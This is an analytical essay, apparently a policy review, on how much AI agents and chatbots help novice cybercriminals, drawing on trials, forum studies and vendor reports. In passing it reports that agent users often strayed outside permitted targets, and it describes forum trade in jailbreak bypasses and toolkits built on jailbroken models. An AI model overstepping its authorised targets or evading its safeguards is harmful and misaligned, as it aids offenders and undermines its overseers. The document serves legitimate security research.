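In *ExploitGym* (2026), which asks AI agents to turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks, results depended heavily on whether standard defences were switched on. With the defences off and a two-hour limit, Claude Mythos Preview running in Claude Code solved 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 running in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 120. With the defences on, the agents still solved some tasks, but substantially fewer. The test included only technical defences, not a security team that could investigate an alarm and shut the attacker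 out.

The size of the target also matters. Opus 4.6 was one of the two models with which Sperisen and colleagues solved all of RAND's challenges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. With a fixed budget, the model completed an average of 9.8 steps. The best single run in the institute's tests completed 22. Larger budgets helped a good deal, and using them took no particular skill. Still, it would have been risky to predict the model's performance against real companies from RAND's challenges alone.

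Passive targets inflate some measures of *uplift* more than others. Suppose AI raises a novice's success rate from 10% to 40% on undefended targets, and defenders would stop half of all attacks, with or without AI. The rates then drop to 5% and 20%, so the gain falls from 30 percentage points to 15, but AI still multiplies the success rate by four. The ratio would fall too if defenders detected agents more often than people. That's plausible, because agent users in *Beyond Automation* often strayed outside their permitted targets, and careless attackers are easier to spot.

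Trials are also unrealistic in that volunteers have to attack the target the researchers chose, which makes the trials understate the danger. An offender can look for an easier target, as the attacker in Amazon's firewall case repeatedly did. A novice whose agent can get into only 1% of companies would almost certainly fail a trial with one target, but would break into about ten companies by trying a thousand.

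### Learning to use AI

Trials whose participants are inexperienced with AI understate how much it could help someone who has had time to practise. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might do well after six months of learning about it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much help from the models as they could have.

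Refusals probably add to this effect. Half of RAND's AI users had at least one request refused, and 40% of those users needed three or more follow-ups. Someone with more practice at rephrasing requests might have lost less time.

Agents reduce the problem of inexperience with AI because they need less guidance. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on a live hacking contest with 95 participants, 41 of whom took part in the study. Agents that wrote their own prompts and chose their own tools avoided the trouble people had directing an AI assistant. They beat most of the human teams and came second overall. If agents do as well for novices as they do alone, a lack of practice with AI will matter much less than in the chatbot trials.

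Trials also give AI to people who might never have chosen to use it. At Hack The Box's 2026 competition, most weaker teams did not use AI agents, according to Help Net Security. If unskilled criminals are equally slow to adopt agents, this may explain part of the conflict between RAND's agent test and the evidence from criminal forums.

### Control groups that use AI in secret

AI is much easier to get hold of than an experimental drug, and volunteers in a control group may use it despite the rules. This makes a trial understate uplift. If secret users benefit as much as everyone else, the effect is simple to calculate:

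Measured gain = true gain × (1 − share of the control group secretly using AI)

If AI truly adds 18 percentage points and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the measured gain will be about 14 points, or 9 if half the group does.

Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the control group's computers and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in that group later admitted to occasional use. Excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions, and about 5% is far too few to hide a large effect. Zhang and colleagues recorded all use of AI on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere, and they had to tell the control group how to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, working "without AI" will get harder to define, even when everybody follows the rules.

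### Models that are out of date on publication

RAND's trial finished in January 2026, and by the time the results came out on 28 May, much better tools were available. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks by how long they take human experts, and tracks the length that models can complete with 80% reliability. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, tasks within reach would have become about four times longer between August 2025, when the trial's newest chatbots were current, and the publication of the results. Newer models have since exceeded the projection.

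A trial that takes nine months to run and publish will probably understate how much current models can help a novice. The clearest evidence of this is RAND's own agent test, published four weeks after the trial. Still, a fourfold increase in task length needn't mean a fourfold increase in uplift.

Changes to safeguards can have the opposite effect. An interviewee who was designing a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing many more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a developer tightens a model's safeguards after a trial, the results will overstate how much the current version helps.

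### Two biology trials with opposite results

The two biology trials mentioned above show how much the choice of task can matter. Both compared novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had only the internet, and both used leading models from around mid-2025.

Zhang and colleagues gave participants difficult questions and problems to work through on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Hong and colleagues tested participants in a laboratory, where 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

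The laboratory result doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished in either group that the data are compatible with AI having more than doubled the completion rate or having cut it by three-quarters. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the organisation that ran the trial, calls completion its "most demanding measure". The AI group did somewhat better on less demanding measures. A larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

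Even that estimate is far below 4.16, and the two intervals don't overlap. The trials also differed in their participants, length and scoring, so the difference in tasks may not explain the whole gap. But anyone who had seen only the computer-based result would have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found. Developers shouldn't rely on question-answering tests to judge whether AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks.

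The comparison with biology can't show that hacking trials exaggerate how much AI helps to the same degree. In biology, a chatbot can only advise, and a person has to do the work by hand. Hacking takes place on a computer, so an AI agent can do the work itself. A capture-the-flag challenge is much closer to a real break-in than a biology question is to laboratory work. Offenders may still struggle to act on AI's advice in the parts of a crime that happen away from a computer, such as collecting and hiding the money, but neither biology trial measured anything like that.

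Both trials also tested chatbots, so they are a better parallel to RAND's trial than to its agent test.

### What better trials could fix

A better design could remove or reduce several of these problems, but others would remain because a realistic experiment would be a crime.

| Problem | Change that would help | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers aren't offenders | Recruit people with similar skills and persistence, and report results for each type separately | Researchers can't ask offenders to commit crimes |
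| Too little time | Run trials for weeks and record progress throughout | Cost, dropouts and changes to the models |
| Flat pay | Pay for success | Real criminal profit requires real victims |
| No fear of arrest | Take away the bonus from anyone the defenders catch | Exposing volunteers to prosecution would be unethical |
| Passive targets | Put a professional security team in the simulated network | Cost; attacking real companies without permission is illegal |
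| Inexperience with AI | Train everyone beforehand and group people by experience | Mainly cost |
| Secret use of AI | Supply restricted computers, and let people confess afterwards without penalty | Some use will go undetected |
| Outdated models | Fix the model version during the trial, then rerun the tasks with each new agent | Developers have to keep old versions available |

The experiment most likely to settle the dispute over agents would compare novices using agents, chatbots or no AI over several weeks, on a simulated network that a security team was defending. It would be legal but expensive, and it would raise an ethical problem, because a trial long enough to be realistic would also teach some volunteers to attack computers.

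Natural experiments could study real offenders instead of stand-ins. Companies often release a product to some customers before others, and one of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested working with them to compare people who get early access with people who are still waiting. If a company released an agent in stages for ordinary commercial reasons, researchers could check whether misuse rose sooner where it was available. Offenders who used stolen accounts or disguised their location would make the comparison less accurate. It would also be unethical for the company to leave a known criminal's account open to see how far an attack would get, so it would have to keep banning the offenders it caught, even though this would cut the observations short.

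## Whether forums would show the change if it were happening

The case that little has changed for unskilled criminals rests partly on how few forum posts show a change. If AI gave them a lot of help, some would boast about it, others would write guides, and sellers would build a market around whatever worked. Hughes and colleagues found little of this in threads up to July 2026 and concluded that the gains were small.

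Any step in this argument could be wrong. Successful beginners may keep quiet or talk elsewhere, and researchers may miss the ones who do talk. Even if beginners really aren't reporting success, that may be weak evidence that nothing has changed. The argument is fairly strong for the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 and much weaker for the agents of 2026.

### Would successful beginners talk?

Many forums would probably show the change. AI was a popular topic on them, and a beginner with a repeatable method would have gained status by showing it off. Beginners also have fewer trade secrets to protect than established criminals, so this reasoning applies best to them.

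People who are making money have more reason to keep quiet. Dupont and colleagues warn that forum members may share common knowledge while keeping their most valuable methods private. In a late 2023 discussion of AI-generated influencers, a forum member quoted by Hughes and colleagues said that the few who succeed avoid attention, most of the others fail, and some of those who fail become gurus who pretend to have succeeded.

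Offenders who use AI have another reason for secrecy. In the conversations that Dupont and colleagues analysed, experienced members generally believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with law enforcement, so describing publicly what they did with their accounts would probably seem risky to them.

Discussion can also die down after a tool succeeds, as Hughes and colleagues think happened with automated article-writing. Comment counts on the dark-web forum Dread may reflect the same pattern. Sundriyal and colleagues compared posts about AI with other posts after ChatGPT's release. In the hacking community, the two drew about the same number of comments. In the communities for stolen card data, where AI was a rare subject, AI posts drew a median of 8 comments, compared with 4 for other posts. The researchers suggest that people treat AI as remarkable only where it is still unusual. The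 card-data result is based on just 29 AI posts, but if the explanation is right, discussion could level off or fade while use continues to spread.

### Who is missing from the forums

Hughes and colleagues used an archive of forums that anyone can join, but other researchers have read more restricted material. Researchers paid a registration fee to read restricted sections of the forum Exploit for *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of services that disguise malware. Dupont and colleagues also had access to Exploit and to other forums that vet their members.

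Few complete beginners belong to vetted forums, so leaving these forums out hides more of what experts do than of what novices do. But experts develop many of the tools that novices use, and an important new tool might circulate among experts for some time before reaching an open forum.

Chat services are a larger gap in the evidence. In November 2025, Flare, the company that supplied data to Dupont and colleagues, was collecting about 150,000 forum and marketplace posts a day, along with more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels, but all 163 conversations in the study came from forums. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube.

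Flashpoint, a company that sells intelligence about criminal groups, says that the "vast majority" of malicious AI development happens in vetted forums and encrypted chats. That may be true, but the claim advertises the company's services. Nobody can calculate that share without knowing how much development happens in places no one is watching.

The most serious problem with using forums to study novices is that they leave out people who have never needed one. Beginners used to go to forums for tools and for help when those didn't work. An AI agent can provide both, so the people it helps most may have the least reason to join. If agents brought thousands of newcomers into cybercrime, forum researchers could miss nearly all of them.

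The best reply is that newcomers also want friends and a sense of belonging, which an agent doesn't provide. This is convincing for teenagers who want to be hackers, but less so for someone who wants to commit one fraud or get revenge on a former employer. Hughes and colleagues report that forum members have also been complaining about falling traffic, which some blame on Google's AI summaries. As forums shrink, the old habit of announcing every success there becomes a poorer guide to whether new offenders will do the same.

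### Who talks too much

A few people write much of what researchers read on forums. On Dread, 8.8% of the accounts studied by Sundriyal and colleagues produced 48.4% of the posts and comments. The median account among the rest wrote two posts or comments and was active for less than a day. A beginner who asked a question, got an answer and left to commit a crime would leave hardly anything for researchers to find.

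Sellers are over-represented because they post to find customers. They also have an incentive to exaggerate, and some aren't selling anything real. Dupont and colleagues left out threads about using AI to make money from cryptocurrency because many looked like attempts to cheat other criminals. They also warn that an unknown number of messages come from security analysts, who have to post regularly to keep up their cover. Hughes and colleagues found members using chatbots to write posts that would build their reputations, so chatbots may have written some of the posts that seem enthusiastic about AI.

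Press coverage also makes forum mentions harder to interpret. In January 2025 a forum member wrote that GhostGPT, a supposed AI for cybercriminals, was all over the news, but that they couldn't find it and wondered whether it existed. A researcher who only counted mentions would have recorded this post as interest in a criminal product.

All of these make AI look more useful than it is. Complaints make it look less useful, because people often go to a forum when something has stopped working, and a beginner whose agent completes the job has nothing to ask. The frustrated beginners of 2026 may therefore not represent all the beginners who tried AI, and there is no reason to expect their complaints to cancel out the sellers' exaggerations.

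### What a missing market can show

Hughes and colleagues make a good argument that forums would show the change even if successful offenders kept quiet about their methods. Somebody would eventually sell tools, adaptations or services based on a new method, and this secondary market would be visible on the forums.

The reply works well for a product that is hard to make and easy to sell. If a closed group had trained a chatbot that let beginners produce working malware, it could have sold access to thousands of people, because many forum members were looking for such a tool. Some of the buyers would have reviewed it. The lack of satisfied customers after three years is good evidence that no such chatbot was widely available.

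Looking for a criminal market is a much less reliable way to detect the change when the useful product is an ordinary commercial agent. Criminals don't need to buy from each other what anyone can get from Anthropic or OpenAI. Hughes and colleagues found that some forum members wanted bots that could browse online marketplaces in a convincingly human way. Others generally told them to use the agents that legitimate companies already offered. No criminal market developed, because a suitable tool was already easy to get.

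In that situation, offenders would be more likely to trade in access to the tools and in help with using them. Hughes and colleagues describe a lively business in reselling chatbot accounts. In *AI in the underground*, the security company Sophos reports that it found people selling access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and that it has seen more offers to hire or work with AI specialists since January 2026. These trades show that offenders want AI, but they don't show what offenders manage to do with it.

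Criminal markets are hard to measure even when researchers know where to look. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023), a study of a market for stolen user profiles, notes that criminal marketplaces increasingly block automated data collection and vet new accounts. Researchers often have to estimate sales from indirect signs such as customer feedback, which sellers have an incentive to fake. Sundriyal and colleagues were studying how people share knowledge about fraud, so they excluded the marketplaces' own channels on Dread and a general jobs community. Their low count of AI mentions can't show whether anyone was selling AI tools or hiring AI specialists in those communities.

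### How a search can hide or exaggerate uplift

Researchers can't read every forum thread, so they use software to select much of what they read. Hughes and colleagues are unusually open about how badly some of their software performed.

The researchers used a topic model, a program that groups similar threads, to follow subjects over time. A topic needed at least ten related threads, and the program put threads that didn't fit any topic into a leftover category. To test the program, the researchers looked at six AI boards on one site and found that it had put 43.7% of the threads there in the leftover category.

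Leaving threads out of the named topics would tend to hide new uses of AI. If 100 threads in a month were about AI, a graph of the named topics might show only 56. A new technique with nine threads would have no topic, even if all nine described a success. The program could also make a practice seem to grow when only the vocabulary had changed, because it might start grouping threads it had previously left out as people settled on standard names for the practice.

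The researchers' random sample didn't depend on the topic model, but it was too small to find rare events reliably. If one thread in 1,000 described a beginner's success, the main set of 97,895 threads would contain about 98 of them, but a random sample of 300 would miss them all about 74% of the time. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions, which makes it much less likely that they overlooked successes this common before 2026.

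The AI classifier was fairly good at finding threads about AI coding but nearly always mislabelled their type.

Hughes and colleagues read the threads themselves rather than taking the classifier's labels at face value. The classifier marked only 106 threads, about 0.1% of the total, as cases in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, which on its own would wrongly suggest that uplift was almost nonexistent. Counting all 2,603 selected threads as evidence of uplift would have overstated it, because many only discussed AI coding in general.

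Reading the selected threads doesn't show what the classifier missed. About 2,080 of the threads it selected (80%) were about AI coding. If just 1% of the 95,292 threads it rejected were too, it missed about 950, or nearly a third of all the relevant threads. Hughes and colleagues don't estimate the share it missed.

The problem is worse for 2026. The classifier had selected 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read for the extension, so only 27 came from outside its selection. The many complaints it turned up are still informative, because a search aimed at AI coding should also have found beginners' successes. But the researchers were much less likely to notice an unexpected use of agents than they were in the earlier data.

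The share of Dread posts and comments about AI was probably higher than the 0.30% Sundriyal and colleagues reported. They searched for a fixed list of terms that includes ChatGPT, Claude and WormGPT but leaves out the word "AI" on its own and DeepSeek, the second most frequently mentioned legal AI tool in Dupont and colleagues' sample.

Dupont and colleagues excluded discussions of AI-generated sexual images, partly because most came from low-level hacking forums. This was reasonable for their purposes, but it removed one of the clearest examples of unskilled people getting what they wanted from AI. They also relied on Flare's search tool, which may have missed slang, especially in languages other than English. They cite an evaluation that found Flare's AI system to be 96% accurate, but accuracy can be misleading when relevant threads are rare. If 3% of threads are relevant, a program that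 rejects every thread is 97% accurate even though it finds none of the relevant ones.

### Advertisements, talk and use

Companies and academics have described similar forums quite differently. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the criminal market for AI tools had "matured" that year and was lowering the barrier to entry for less sophisticated offenders. Sophos found curiosity and a "knowledge gap", with people asking each other for help with basic setup and everything after it. The academic studies found a lot of interest but few convincing successes.

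Much of the disagreement comes from treating different things as evidence of use. Google tracked posts and advertisements on English- and Russian-language forums and listed what sellers claimed their products could do. Almost every notable tool was advertised as helping with phishing. Many had a free version with advertisements and paid tiers with more features, as legitimate software does. This is good evidence that sellers had become more professional, but it doesn't show that the products worked or that beginners used them successfully.

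Google's summary also makes a firmer claim than its full report. The body of the report says that such tools "can enable" offenders with limited technical ability to do more. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter article, the head of Google's threat intelligence unit says that the market's development "has lowered the barrier to entry" (Joyce, 2025). Neither measures what beginners could do before and after the tools became available.

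A later Google report, from February 2026, gives a reason to distrust the advertisements. According to the technology news site Cloud Wars, the report found that many AI attack toolkits relied on jailbroken models, although their sellers claimed to have developed the toolkits independently.

Sophos was more cautious about the advertisements it collected, most of them from March and April 2026. It said it hadn't validated the sellers' claims and noted that some sellers were using AI mainly as a marketing label. One seller promoted an update to Cobalt Strike, a long-established attack simulation tool that criminals often misuse, by highlighting a connection to Claude. Sophos thought features like this mostly add convenience. It also reported that only a limited number of offenders had added generative AI to the tools they use to deceive people.

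| Source | What the researchers looked at | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Features and prices of AI tools, and discussion of them | Mostly advertisements |
| Sophos, 2026 | Advertisements, job offers and requests for help | Advertisements and talk |
| Dupont and colleagues, January–July 2025 | Sellers' claims, buyers' doubts and other discussion | Advertisements and talk |
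| Sundriyal and colleagues, 2018–January 2026 | How often people mentioned AI | Talk |
| Hughes and colleagues, November 2022–July 2026 | Discussion, including people's accounts of their own results | Talk, with some self-reported use |

None of these sources includes direct observation of people using AI to commit crimes. Hughes and colleagues came closest because they looked for offenders' descriptions of what happened when they tried using AI, so their sceptical reading is more relevant to novices than Google's description of the market.

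Google's other work has better evidence of attackers using AI. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of AI, based on investigations of real attacks and misuse of its Gemini model. *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that by September the group's researchers thought it safe to assume that all attackers were using AI "in some capacity". In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks.

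These statements can be true while forums remain fairly quiet. "In some capacity" would include a skilled attacker who uses a chatbot to translate an email. Google also sees governments and professional gangs that have little reason to post on an open forum. Its reports give strong reason not to judge attackers in general by forum silence, but they don't show that beginners have become capable.

### How much silence should count

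Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Take the claim that AI is giving widespread uplift to novices, and let "silence" mean that researchers find few credible accounts of it on the forums:

P(uplift | silence) = P(silence | uplift) × P(uplift) ÷ P(silence)

P(silence) is the overall chance of silence, whether or not there is uplift. Suppose somebody starts out thinking that widespread uplift is as likely as not, so P(uplift) is 50%. They also think silence would have a probability of 0.9 without uplift, and only 0.3 with it because successful beginners would usually be noticed. The calculation is:

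(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25%

The silence halves their belief in uplift. But if successful beginners would usually escape notice, so that silence has a probability of 0.7 even with uplift, the result is:

(0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.35 ÷ 0.80 = 44%

If unskilled attackers who succeeded with AI would be unlikely to post about it, the absence of such posts on forums is only weak evidence that AI isn't helping them. People who agree on all the findings can therefore disagree about what they imply, because they differ on how visible success would be.

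Nobody has measured how likely forums are to miss a real change, but a probability near 0.3 seems reasonable for chatbots up to the end of 2025. Many beginners wanted chatbots to work, sellers had three years to provide something useful, and the researchers read a great deal of forum material. For agents in the first half of 2026, 0.7 seems closer, because the tools were sold openly, their users needed forums less, and the researchers had only about six months of data and a small sample.

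Repeating the calculation for every forum study that finds no sign of the change would be a mistake. If each study had a 0.3 probability of finding nothing when the change is happening and 0.9 when it is not, two independent studies that found nothing would lower the belief that it is happening from 50% to 10%. But if both studies miss people who never post, the second result adds little to the first. The studies also overlap in coverage, since 26 of the 163 threads that Dupont and colleagues analysed came from Dread.

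By the same reasoning, advertisements for AI tools are weak evidence that AI helps unskilled attackers, because sellers would probably promote the tools whether or not they worked. If the chance of a busy market is 95% with uplift and 90% without it, seeing one raises a 50% belief in uplift to only 51%.

### Leaked chats, interviews and court records

Leaked messages from criminal groups could show how their members use AI. They should be more candid than advertisements, because colleagues discuss failures, ask for help and complain about tools. But leaks usually expose organised groups with experienced members, and some are too old to be useful here. The ransomware group Conti's internal chats, for example, leaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

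For a lone beginner, the nearest equivalent would be private notes or saved AI sessions. Such records can be useful. The files that Amazon's investigators found on the firewall attacker's server recorded repeated failures that the attacker would have had little reason to publicise. But unlucky or careless attackers are more likely to leave such files exposed, so the files may make offenders in general look less competent than they are.

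Hughes and colleagues recommend interviewing members of these communities. Much of the interview research they cite relied on police and other experts, who mostly know about offenders who came to their attention. Interviewing offenders directly has a similar problem, because the people available are those who have been caught or are willing to talk. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (2022), a review of earlier research, warns of this problem and adds that studies of students and young people may not reflect technically sophisticated or organised crime. The second limitation matters less here, because young people with little experience are among those whom AI might help most.

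An interviewer could ask what someone had tried before using AI, where they had got stuck and what the AI did next. Saved sessions would help check the answers, because a defendant might exaggerate the AI's role to seem less responsible, or somebody hoping for respect as a hacker might play it down.

Court records could also test whether forums are still the right place to look. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) searched forums for the online names of convicted offenders to judge which communities mattered most. Its list of cases ran to 2021 and, as the paper acknowledges, might not represent all arrested offenders. Researchers could repeat the search with people convicted of AI-assisted attacks since 2025. If most of the beginners among them had never joined a forum, a lack of forum posts about such attacks would be very poor evidence about people like them.

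## What holds unskilled criminals back: skill, business or safeguards

There are three main explanations for why AI hasn't turned more beginners into capable attackers. Beginners may already be able to buy what AI would give them. They may be able to break into a computer but not make money from it. Or the safeguards on AI models may be stopping them.

Explanations based on skill, business and safeguards all fit both the slow uptake of AI for hacking and its quick uptake by spammers. AI-written text was more varied than the templates spammers already had, they knew how to earn money from it, and safeguards are unlikely to block a request for a blog post.

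The explanations predict different effects as models improve. If beginners can already buy tools that meet their needs, better models will change little until they clearly beat those tools, and then offenders could switch quickly. If the business side is the hard part, better models will lead to more break-ins but not much more income. If safeguards are working, how much AI helps criminals will depend on the best model they can use freely, however good the guarded models become.

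More than one of these barriers could matter at once. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 beginners try to commit a crime with AI. Safeguards stop 70% of them, 80% of the rest fail to break in, and 95% of those who break in never get paid, so only three make any money. Removing the safeguards alone would raise that number to 10, perfect technical help alone would raise it to 15, and ensuring that everyone who broke in got paid would raise it to 60. In this example, AI that made hacking easy would help more beginners make money, but most would still make none.

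### Bought tools as the real alternative

Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful uplift as what a model adds "beyond what conventional tools already enable". For a criminal, those tools include scripts and services that other criminals sell, but trials usually compare AI with a search engine.

Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, tested 38 novices on eight attack tasks. For some attempts the novices had code written by AI models from mid-2025, and for others they had only the internet. Over 101 attempts, those with the AI's code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). This is fairly good evidence that ready-made code helps novices. But script kiddies have always relied on ready-made code, and a real one could have bought or downloaded some without AI.

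The choice of comparison can greatly change how much AI appears to help. Suppose a novice succeeds 5% of the time with web search, 20% with AI and 18% with a bought tool. AI then adds 15 percentage points over web search but only 2 over the bought tool.

| AI compared with | Success without AI | Uplift in percentage points | Uplift as a ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5% | 15 | 4 | About 120 |
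| A bought tool | 18% | 2 | 1.1 | About 10,000 |

The last column shows how large a trial must be to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of ordinary size could easily detect the 15-point uplift but would almost certainly miss the 2-point one. So if bought tools are nearly as good as AI, researchers who made the more realistic comparison would probably find no statistically significant difference.

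The right comparison also depends on the offender, because some beginners have no money or don't know where to buy tools. If 60% of beginners would otherwise use the bought tool and 40% would use web search, the average uplift in this example is about 7 points.

Offenders can also use AI and a bought tool together. If that raised their success rate to 30%, AI would add 12 percentage points to the rate with the tool alone, compared with 2 points if it replaced the tool. A trial could test this by giving one group AI, one a ready-made tool, one both and one neither. Researchers shouldn't pay criminals for the tools, but they could use legal security-testing software and hire someone to act as a helpful seller.

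### Why an agent might beat a bought tool

Agents weaken the argument that beginners can already buy what they need. A script usually exploits one weakness and is useless once the target fixes it. Sperisen and colleagues point out that Claude Code can write and run such scripts on demand, so a beginner whose first attempt fails can get another script straight away.

Agents can also be cheap, as RAND's test showed, though low cost is no advantage over an old script that costs nothing.

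An AI agent may be most attractive to beginners because they don't have to trust a seller. Criminals often cheat each other, and beginners are probably the easiest to cheat. If half of all sellers took the money and delivered nothing, leaving the buyer with web search, the success rate for people who try to buy a tool would fall from 18% to 11.5%. AI's uplift over buying would rise from 2 percentage points to 8.5.

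But someone using a commercial agent has to trust that the AI company won't close the account or pass its records to the police. Hughes and colleagues found forum members looking for cheap premium accounts and ways round bans. This trade attracted scammers, so beginners who get AI through it must again trust a seller.

Some evidence suggests that AI lets unskilled people use a wide range of attack techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study of 832 banned accounts, reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company attributes the small gap to AI doing technical work for its users. That may be right, but beginners could also use many techniques without understanding them by buying tools, and the study has no figures from before AI for comparison.

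AI may also help beginners indirectly, through the tools they buy. The British ransomware seller in Anthropic's 2025 report apparently couldn't have built the product without Claude, but the buyers didn't need to use AI at all. Malware with no AI built in could still be AI-written. As this becomes more common, buying a tool will no longer be a real alternative to using AI, and trials that give AI to novices won't measure the uplift they get from tools that sellers made with it.

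### Breaking in and getting paid

Hughes and colleagues argue that coding "was not a rate limiting step" for criminal businesses, because the administrative side matters more, and police and companies try to make that side harder. In the late 2023 discussion of AI-generated influencers, one forum member bet that if 5,000 people tried to copy a successful one, 4,995 would fail. Anyone could generate the pictures, but the company behind that influencer had spent heavily on advertising and fake followers, which few imitators could afford.

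Some of the criminals in Anthropic's September 2026 report already had a way to make money. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates ran an online shop for stolen card details and used Claude to develop it. The Seoul group, by contrast, earned almost nothing from its extra break-ins. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that AI is worth much more to people who already have a criminal business.

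The study of the dark-web forum Dread shows that one person rarely covers a whole fraud. Sundriyal and colleagues sorted the forum's nine communities into six stages, from building technical capability to cashing out. Of the 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted in only one stage. Only 89 were active in all three later stages and at least one earlier stage, and these had typically been on the forum for more than two years. People may use several accounts or do things they never post about. But if most fraud depends on specialists, a beginner whose AI agent can break into a bank's systems still has to find people who can move the money and persuade them to cooperate.

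### Does little talk about AI mean little use?

Most discussion of AI on the Dread forum was about the technical side of crime. Of the 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, 62% were in the hacking community and only eight were in the communities about banks and money laundering, which cover carrying out fraud and cashing out. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if technical work was already the easier part and AI mainly made that part easier.

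But those two communities account for only eight of the more than 1,000 mentions partly because they are small. Together they produced 17,698 posts and comments, less than 5% of the total. If they had mentioned AI at the same rate as the six communities other than hacking, they would have mentioned it about 25 times. They therefore mentioned AI about a third as often as would be expected for their size.

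Sundriyal and colleagues also report that the first mention in the banks community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the laundering community came 27 months after. They suggest these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning defenders might get. I wouldn't rely on either figure, since a single earlier post would have changed it.

Silence about AI probably means more in the laundering community than in the one about banks. Posts about banks drew few replies, and Sundriyal and colleagues think they are mostly offers that people follow up in private. Posts about laundering drew the most replies of any stage, perhaps because every case is different and mistakes are expensive. People who were getting good advice from a chatbot therefore had plenty of chances to recommend it, though some may have stopped posting. The researchers expect that if AI ever becomes useful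 in the later stages of fraud, it will show up in the laundering community first.

Records of what people asked Claude to do avoid this problem because they show use rather than talk. In Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts, moving through a network, gaining higher privileges, taking data out and causing damage together made up only 8.7% of the observed activity, less than hiding from defences alone. So AI use was also light in the later stages of computer attacks, although Anthropic may have banned some people before they got that far. The study can't settle the question for fraud, because the catalogue it uses mainly covers what attackers do to computers and has little on money laundering.

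Sundriyal and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether AI has reached a real limit in the later stages, is still spreading, or is something operators prefer not to discuss.

### What beginners learn from other people

Beginners may also need other criminals for things AI can't easily provide, such as the companionship that draws many of them to forums. Hughes and colleagues quote one member who was annoyed by automated replies and wrote that forums were "inherently human".

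Contact with other criminals also matters for practical reasons. Experienced members can tell a beginner which schemes still pay and which sellers are honest, and can introduce the beginner to people who would never deal with a stranger. A chatbot can explain how money laundering works in general, but it can't vouch for a seller or a beginner.

AI could still replace part of what a mentor does. RAND's novices gained most on the first questions of each attack chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think motivation may have been part of the reason. If encouragement from an AI can keep a lone beginner going, lacking a community will be less of an obstacle. The trial can't show whether it can, because the volunteers already had a task, a target and a researcher expecting them to try.

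Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future measurements focus on bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Capture-the-flag challenges leave out trust and getting paid, which may be the real bottlenecks. Researchers could add a simulated market in which participants have to find a buyer for what they steal and avoid being cheated.

### Evidence that safeguards slow people down

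The models refused requests from half of the AI users in RAND's trial, and Aguirre and colleagues conclude that this made participants less efficient. They don't report a comparison with the same models without safeguards, so it isn't clear how many more people would have completed an attack if the models had never refused.

Forum members became frustrated with bypasses for AI safeguards after late 2024. Methods that worked were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. By 2026 the methods were becoming more elaborate, which suggests that the simple ones had stopped working. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are useful even when people can get round them, because the extra effort and cost make it hard to build a large criminal operation on a model. They acknowledge that this may be surprising from a paper so critical of the AI industry.

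This is in some tension with their argument about skill. If a lack of coding skill never held criminal businesses back, refusing to help criminals write code can't have made much difference to those businesses. Safeguards should matter most where the model's output is itself the harm, or where offenders need huge amounts of it.

Fake nude images are the clearest case of AI letting untrained people do what they previously needed a specialist for. Sellers charged for these images in 2023, which suggests that many buyers couldn't easily make their own. In early 2026 the image generator in Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, let untrained users make sexualised images of real women with very few restrictions. But someone with an AI-written attack script still has to find a target, get in and profit from the attack.

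Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring how well safeguards work by tracking the prices of services that bypass them. Stronger safeguards should raise these prices. Competition or cheaper computing can also lower them, so researchers would need to compare them with the prices of similar services that don't depend on a bypass.

Safeguards also appear to have worked at Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its strongest model classes. The company says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

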